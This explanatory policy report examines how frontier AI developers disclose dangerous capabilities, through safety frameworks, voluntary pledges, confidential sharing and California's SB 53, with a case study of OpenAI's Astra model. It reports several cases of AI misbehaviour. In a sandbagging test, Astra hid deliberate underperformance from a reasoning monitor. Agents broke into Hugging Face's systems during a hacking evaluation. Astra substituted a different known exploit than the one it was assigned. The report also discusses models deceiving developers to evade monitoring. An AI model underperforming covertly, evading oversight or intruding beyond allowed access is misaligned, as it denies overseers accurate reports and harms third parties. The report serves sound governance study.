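# Capability Disclosure for Frontier AI: What Developers Must Report, What They Choose to Report, and Why

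## What capability disclosure is and how it began

Capability disclosure means telling the public, a government or another outside party what testers have found an AI system can do. It matters most for dangerous capabilities, which could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models, usually test for these capabilities before anyone else can. They then decide, within limits set by a few recent laws, how much of what they find to disclose.

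On 7 August 2026 one of these companies, OpenAI, published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice about Astra, a model it had not yet released. It said it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level on its own scale. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. For most of those four weeks, outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's own statements.

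Besides having more time, a developer can run versions of a model that rarely refuse a request, read the model's step-by-step reasoning, and use as much computing power on a test as it likes. Outsiders usually get less. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it needed were missing. It also had too little time to finish testing how well overseers could monitor the model on long autonomous tasks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments persistently have less information than industry. One of its examples is the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts left out general-purpose models.

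Many people could act on knowledge of a model's capabilities. In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's model Mythos to make sure that the banks were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Software maintainers can patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Customers can judge what a model is good for and how often its safeguards will interrupt legitimate work. The public can check whether a company has kept its promises. Rivals learn what is achievable, and perhaps how far they can relax their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI acknowledges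 this publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Attackers can read the disclosures too, which is the usual argument for leaving some things out.

### From a test to a published result

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers set out both in a safety framework, which is a published policy on severe risks. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, the group makes a recommendation,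 and top management accepts or rejects it, with a board committee overseeing. No outside body has a vote at any stage. At launch, the company publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, results and safeguards.

Developers choose which tests to run. To assess Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI used four public benchmarks and two of its own and brought in experts, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It dropped three older evaluations, two of them because they had become too easy to distinguish between models. Dropping such tests is sensible, but it means outsiders can no longer use them to compare new models with earlier ones. One of the public benchmarks, ExploitBench, supplies 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI distrusted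 the result because the model might have seen these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second test set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about.

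The developer also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could attack a widely used browser, it gave the model web access, a very high reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that can share the work). Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack, but experts then found that the target lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to beat the official release. A team that stopped after a day would have had no browser attack to report. Because more effort can reveal more ability, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

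Theway refusals are counted can decide a test's outcome. On a 60-question test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra answered 63% correctly, well under the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. But many of the misses were refusals, and when OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, as it does to be cautious, the score rises to 90%. A score might also be low because of sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below true ability, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it of its own accord. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the test measured its ability to hide sandbagging rather than its inclination to do so. OpenAI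 still concluded that it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

The developer then compares the evidence with its threshold, and no score settles that comparison. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI's own experts had watched it defeat a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI also engaged Irregular, a security company, as a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews the developer's risk assessment). Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI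 rated Astra Critical, although a company that wanted a lower rating could have argued that the evidence did not cover "many" systems.

Developers also write and revise the thresholds. OpenAI set provisional pass marks for three new biology tests with help from a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting them was difficult. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of level, the "tracked capability level", to its framework in April 2026.

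The safeguard decision follows from the rating. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, suspended work that fell short of new security rules, and continued smaller runs under tighter control. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. At release, it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these steps amounted to the halt the framework required, because the system card only summarizes the internal Safeguards Report.

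Finally, the developer decides what to publish. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra had broken into and how the attacks worked, with good reason, since users might still be running unpatched versions. Other omissions are harder to classify. The 1 September announcement described the browser attack but didn't mention that the first success was against a weakened target. The system card added this two days later. The card gives Irregular's totals, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also breaks them down by difficulty, showing that success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges but only from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. A developer can also change a card after publishing it. Within three weeks, OpenAI had corrected a set of health scores that came from a misconfigured test and removed a chart that it thought was confusing.

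### Capabilities, processes, incidents and confidential sharing

Disclosing a capability means reporting what a model can do, such as a statement that Astra broke into a hardened browser. This is different from disclosing a safety process, such as who at OpenAI reads which report. Companies often publish the two together but can give far more detail about one than the other, so a bank can read an excellent safety framework without learning whether the latest model could get into its systems.

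Incident reporting differs from capability disclosure because it covers events. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines incident reporting as formally notifying an authority that a qualifying event has occurred. California's law calls the events that a frontier developer must report to the state "critical safety incidents." In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Sol was rated High, one step below Critical. Astra, which was rated Critical, was not involved. A rule that required only incident reports would therefore have produced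 a report on Sol but not on Astra.

Confidential sharing limits who receives the information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", and to use it only for safety and security. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing with more parties, at different levels of access. Governments would see everything, including plans for training runs. Rival developers and independent experts would see risks, incidents and safeguards but no commercial secrets, and developers would receive information only if they contributed their own. Confidential channels can carry details that should not be published, but the public cannot tell whether anything was shared. The Forum also warns that firms will share less if what they share can trigger a legal duty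 to report.

Much AI capability also stays inside companies through internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model in-house, often before or without releasing it publicly. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but it is unclear whether this covers a model that only employees use.

### From free choice to legal duty

Capability disclosure ranges from voluntary to mandatory. OpenAI's August notice about Astra was close to fully voluntary, because OpenAI had promised in its framework to report results at deployment and issued the notice weeks earlier. A public pledge is slightly more binding, since breaking it damages the developer's reputation, though there is usually no other penalty.

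A law can make a developer's self-written policy binding, as California's SB 53 partly does. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and to serve as the public summary that goes with the EU's Code of Practice. The company also keeps its Preparedness Framework, which sets a much higher threshold for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

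Holding a company legally to its own words can lead to disputes over what those words mean. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Developers that expect such disputes have a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

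At the compulsory end of the scale, the law specifies what a developer must report, as SB 53 does for critical safety incidents. Few reporting duties are that complete. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to give the government their results from red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers, for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As Kolt and colleagues point out, the order did not specify exactly what the reports must contain. A summary of their proposals, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, lists incentives for both voluntary and compulsory reporting. Under a voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit and earn it back by reporting in good faith. Under a compulsory one, the law could shield them from liability for what they disclose and punish false reports.

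### From the 2023 pledges to the first laws

In July 2023 leading developers promised the White House, among other things, to report their systems' capabilities and limitations. The executive order followed in October. That month the UK government also asked companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it was about to host. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gave them nine optional practices, including informing the authorities whenever a model reached a risk threshold and again before its release. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies pledged to publish similar frameworks.

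The federal duty ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order. Binding rules came instead from the EU and California. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. California enacted SB 53 that September, with effect from January 2026. Both adopted the safety framework, which companies had devised for themselves, and allowed regulators to hold companies to it. Models became more capable quickly over the same months. Mythos alarmed the US Treasury in April 2026, and OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in September.

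### The kinds of evidence

The two most important questions about capability disclosure are how closely reported results match what models can do, and whether having to disclose changes what developers do. Different evidence bears on each question.

Independent tests are the most direct check on whether a developer's disclosures are accurate. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that Astra and its successor had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate Astra above Sol. However, the report came three months after Astra's release, and the institute had switched the safeguards off, so it measured what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user can get them to do. The result still had practical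 use. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Experiments that vary test conditions can show how much a score changes with effort, tools or a model's reluctance, but not which conditions a company used in its own unobserved tests. Scorecards cover many companies at once by counting what they publish, so they count false statements the same as true ones.

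Laws and frameworks show what developers are obliged to do, and company statements show the reasons they are willing to give in public, but there is less evidence of how developers behave. Economic theory can predict which results a self-interested firm would reveal if the theory's assumptions hold, especially those about what the audience already knows. California's law is the closest thing to a direct test, with one year of data from a handful of firms. Long records and comparisons of conduct before and after a rule took effect are available only from other industries, where what inspectors measured was often simpler than a model's ability to hack.

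## What companies have volunteered to report

Most leading developers promised to report on their models' capabilities well before any law required it. They made joint promises at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and many then set out the details in their own safety frameworks. Because the companies wrote these frameworks themselves, they can change them, and they have changed the most important promises a good deal.

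### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies signed a common list of commitments on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists these as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

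In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company agreed to publish a report on every significant new public release. The report would cover the company's safety evaluations, the limitations that affect how people should use the model, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies had to publish results on dangerous capabilities only as far as this was "responsible", and the text named nobody else to judge that. They also promised to set up or join a forum where companies and governments could share information on dangerous capabilities.

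These duties applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, then represented by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear whether this threshold was meant to rise with each new release. If it was, a company in second place might never have had to report. The reporting promise did not cover models that a company used only in-house. The text set no deadline or penalty, and the companies intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

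Sixteen companies signed the second set of promises in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They repeated the promise to report capabilities and limitations publicly. The main addition was a promise to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. It would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that level.

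The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They promised to share the more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders take part in their risk assessments, "if at all". A company could therefore keep this last promise by saying that none do.

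Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty signatories. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies safety policies, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai.

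METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and only seven include a commitment to bring out a model's full ability during tests. The lack of this last commitment matters most for disclosure, because a low score may only mean that the test failed to bring out what the model can do. Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores to judge their models, but neither makes this commitment.

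### The current frameworks compared

METR's comparison shows that the frameworks cover different risks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, checked which companies had promised to notify a government of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, and the current version is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Framework | Severe risks covered | Form of the thresholds | Promise to notify a government |
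|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Four abilities described in words | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two levels, High and Critical | None found |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels" for each risk | "Aims" to share information on a serious unmitigated risk |
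| Meta (as of late 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high and critical risk, judged against attack scenarios | None found |
| xAI (as of late 2025) | Malicious use; loss of control | Numerical scores | None found |

Even where two companies cover the same risk, they don't measure it against the same baseline. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model that adds little to what other current tools offer could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. On Microsoft's four-level scale, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science or engineering education, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for people with little skill. A government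 therefore can't assume that two models rated High by different companies are equally dangerous.

Anthropic's framework, oddly, has no threshold for hacking. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, compare the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They note that hacking was never a formal category, but the old policy listed it as a capability under active assessment, and the February 2026 rewrite removed the reference. Two months later, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the US Treasury. Anthropic still reports hacking findings in its system cards, but its framework does not require it to assess hacking ability.

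Anthropic has made the most detailed promises about what to publish and when. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it judges significantly riskier in certain respects than those it has already reported on. These internal models include, at a minimum, any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must give the evaluation results, the safeguards in place, an estimate of the remaining risk, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. OpenAI ties publication to deployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*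 reported that OpenAI planned to publish its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports with each new model. For Astra, OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report.

Anthropic may redact the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, prevent misuse or preserve privacy, among other reasons. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. Anthropic needs an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions stop readers from judging the risk for themselves. The reviewer must then see the nearly complete report and publish an opinion on it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review.

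Anthropic's models count as "highly capable" only if they could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if the normal rate were a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count a dramatic speedup from AI if other factors slowed research enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. A company could automate a large part of its research without triggering an outside review, as long as it still needed some of its researchers.

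Companies promise much less to governments. In 2025 Anthropic still had a firm commitment to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, its second safety level. That condition was met in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.4 of its policy has no such requirement, although Anthropic does promise to share the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons with policymakers if a model reaches the threshold for those weapons. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the authorities if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which would exclude a model whose risks the company believes it has under control.

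Companies also control the text of their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new version and a list of changes by the day the new version takes effect. All twelve companies in METR's count expect to update their frameworks, and the Seoul commitments permit this if they explain why.

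### Rewriting the promises

OpenAI's largest rewrite came in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new version allows it to release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and adds the clause on less cautious rivals. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that safety will increasingly depend on real-world safeguards, and promises a sharper focus on the most important risks and stricter requirements for minimizing them. Experts disagreed about the result, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI rarely specifies how confident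 it must be that a safeguard works. This seems right to me about the incentives, since OpenAI can hardly break its commitment where it hasn't said how much proof it needs.

Anthropic's earlier changes were smaller, but they tended to loosen requirements that the company had found hard to meet. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The new version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also dropped a rule that testers use 1% of training compute on elicitation. In May 2025, the month it activated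 ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. Each change had a plausible reason, but each also removed a fixed standard that outsiders had been able to refer to.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, went much further. It dropped the public commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The strongest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would follow only if it had a clear lead or if its competitors did the same.

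Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time a trial ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the third was that a single company might find the highest safeguards impossible to implement. In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

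Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold also left considerable room for judgment. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, and there is no evidence that it misjudged the model, but nobody outside the company could have checked the decision.

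Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected it to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had reserved the right to do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Williams and Freund accept this, but note that many readers had taken the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and defends deployment anyway will cause less alarm. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

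On balance, Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably, mainly because of the Risk Reports and because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Whether they are right depends on how candid the reports are. Anthropic now has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, so it should be more willing to do so, but it also commits itself to less when it does.

### Confidential channels

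Companies can tell governments things that they would not publish, or let government staff test a model. At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided the access they had agreed to. The UK institute has since tested many models, including Astra, though a company can still limit how much time and information the institute gets.

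In the United States, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the government in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could presumably submit a model a few days before launch and still claim to have taken part. The UK institute's experience with Astra suggests that a few days may not be enough.

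Rival companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its agreement of March 2025 covers six members, Amazon among them, but not xAI. The Frontier Model Forum defines three categories of information that members may share:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
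- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including information on who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

If a Forum member finds a new way to get dangerous biological information out of its model, it can share the method with the other members, who may use it to improve their tests and defences but not to make their products more competitive. The Forum lists nine permitted uses and has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and avoid breaching antitrust law.

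After a year, the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member firms, but it gave no examples and did not say how often anyone had shared a capability of concern. The Future of Life Institute had already said it was unclear how exactly the agreement was being used. Members have good reason to share jailbreaks, since the same one may work on everyone's models. They have less reason to share an unreleased model's capabilities, since competitors could learn how far ahead they are. The reported improvements could therefore come entirely from the first two categories. Governments are not part of the arrangement, although the Forum is exploring how to include them.

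### Two designs for sharing more

Kolt and colleagues designed their responsible reporting scheme to overcome this reluctance. It would work roughly as follows.

1. A developer sorts its information into three groups: how it builds and deploys its models, what risks and harms they pose, and what safeguards it uses. The second group includes test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and near misses in which no harm occurred.
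2. It sends all three groups to government bodies that have the security, expertise and independence to handle them. It may choose to tell only some agencies about a particularly dangerous capability.
3. It sends the second and third groups to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information of their own. An incident report, for instance, would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture and training data. Kolt and colleagues call this differential disclosure.
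4. Before rivals and experts see a potentially embarrassing report, someone removes the developer's name. Governments still receive the named version.
5. The experts advise the government on what the reports mean and what else to ask for. Governments and developers then change their rules, tests or safeguards in response.

Anonymity is the weakest part of the proposal. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might recognize a developer from its tests, and this would often happen because there are so few companies at the frontier. The categories of information also overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, which rivals may see, but it is also a commercial advantage that should be kept from them. The paper leaves open whether a developer should report at set times or whenever a model reaches some level of ability.

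O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, were more concerned with speed. They wanted the people who could defend against a new capability to learn of it before the public did, and borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers privately warn a software maker about a flaw so that it can issue a fix before attackers hear of it. "Dual-use" means that a capability can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. Their process has four steps:

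1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers evidence of a dangerous capability and reports it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.
2. A coordinator, preferably a US government office that Congress has chosen for the task, collects the reports and decides which ones deserve attention.
3. The coordinator passes these to defenders, mainly groups of government agencies with a lead agency for each type of risk, but also AI companies and providers of computing power.
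4. The defenders study the capability and respond. They might fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, strengthen the model's safeguards or tighten security at the data centres that run it.

In one hypothetical case, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking. The government then works with the developer to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. If this system had existed in August 2026, OpenAI would have reported its concerns about Astra to the coordinator, and software makers could have started preparing before the public notice.

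The design depends on a clear definition of a reportable capability, but the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed widely agreed that current definitions were too vague. Companies afraid of penalties might then send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while those unsure of their legal protection might report too little. The proposal also assumes that good tests exist or will exist, and it applies only to the United States.

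Nobody has adopted either design in full. The Forum's agreement resembles Kolt and colleagues' exchange between developers, but without the governments and independent experts. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen a federal reporting duty that President Trump revoked seven months after they published. The executive order of June 2026 creates a clearinghouse, which NHPR says will review and share information on vulnerabilities. That would include a weakness in a bank's software, but it might not include a finding that a new model can discover such weaknesses by itself.

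## What the laws require and whom they cover

California was the first state to make some of these promises binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027, and many of the same companies are also subject to the EU's AI Act. These laws mostly require a developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, summarize what it found, and report serious incidents to the authorities. None of them requires a developer to publish its capability evaluations in full.

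### Whom SB 53 covers

In California, whether a company has to report depends on its training compute and its revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, so a model with 500 billion active parameters would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

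Most duties concerning dangerous capabilities apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must publish a few basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the Act's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a start-up with billions in investment and little revenue would break the law by concealing an incident but face no fine under the Act.

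The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition excludes many crimes committed with a model's help. If a criminal gang used a model to break into banks and directed it at every step, the developer could argue that the Act does not cover this use because the gang was overseeing the model.

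### What large developers must disclose

A large developer must publish a safety framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models in-house. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, so it could release a model under the changed framework before anyone outside the company has read it. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline, committing the company to publish changes by the day they take effect.

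A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. The developer can instead publish this information in a system card. The Act doesn't prescribe any tests or require the developer to state how much effort it put into elicitation or how it counted refusals, so two developers could report the same score after very different tests. Because the report only has to summarize assessments made under the developer's framework, the developer can keep results from other tests private.

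The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use. A limited release to selected customers counts, but sharing the model with an outside evaluator does not. Under these rules, OpenAI could have said nothing publicly about Astra's hacking ability until it released the model.

Developers do not have to publish reports on models they use only in-house. A large developer must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and gives the office in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the office's portal, where developers can file these summaries confidentially. The Act exempts the summaries from the state's public-records law and does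 not give the office a right to see the underlying assessments.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
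- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

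If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not qualify. Discovering that a model has a dangerous new ability would not qualify either.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act does not provide for routine review of redactions.

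### Developers write the rules they must follow

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with a framework that the developer writes itself. The state does not approve the document, set a minimum threshold or require anyone to stop development at a particular level of ability. Once a company has described how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, it breaks the law if it departs from that description. California could therefore fine a company for skipping a test it had promised to run before every release, but not a rival that had never mentioned the test.

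The Act limits this somewhat by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A company that hid a bad result would probably be liable, while one that ran a weak test and honestly believed the result might not be.

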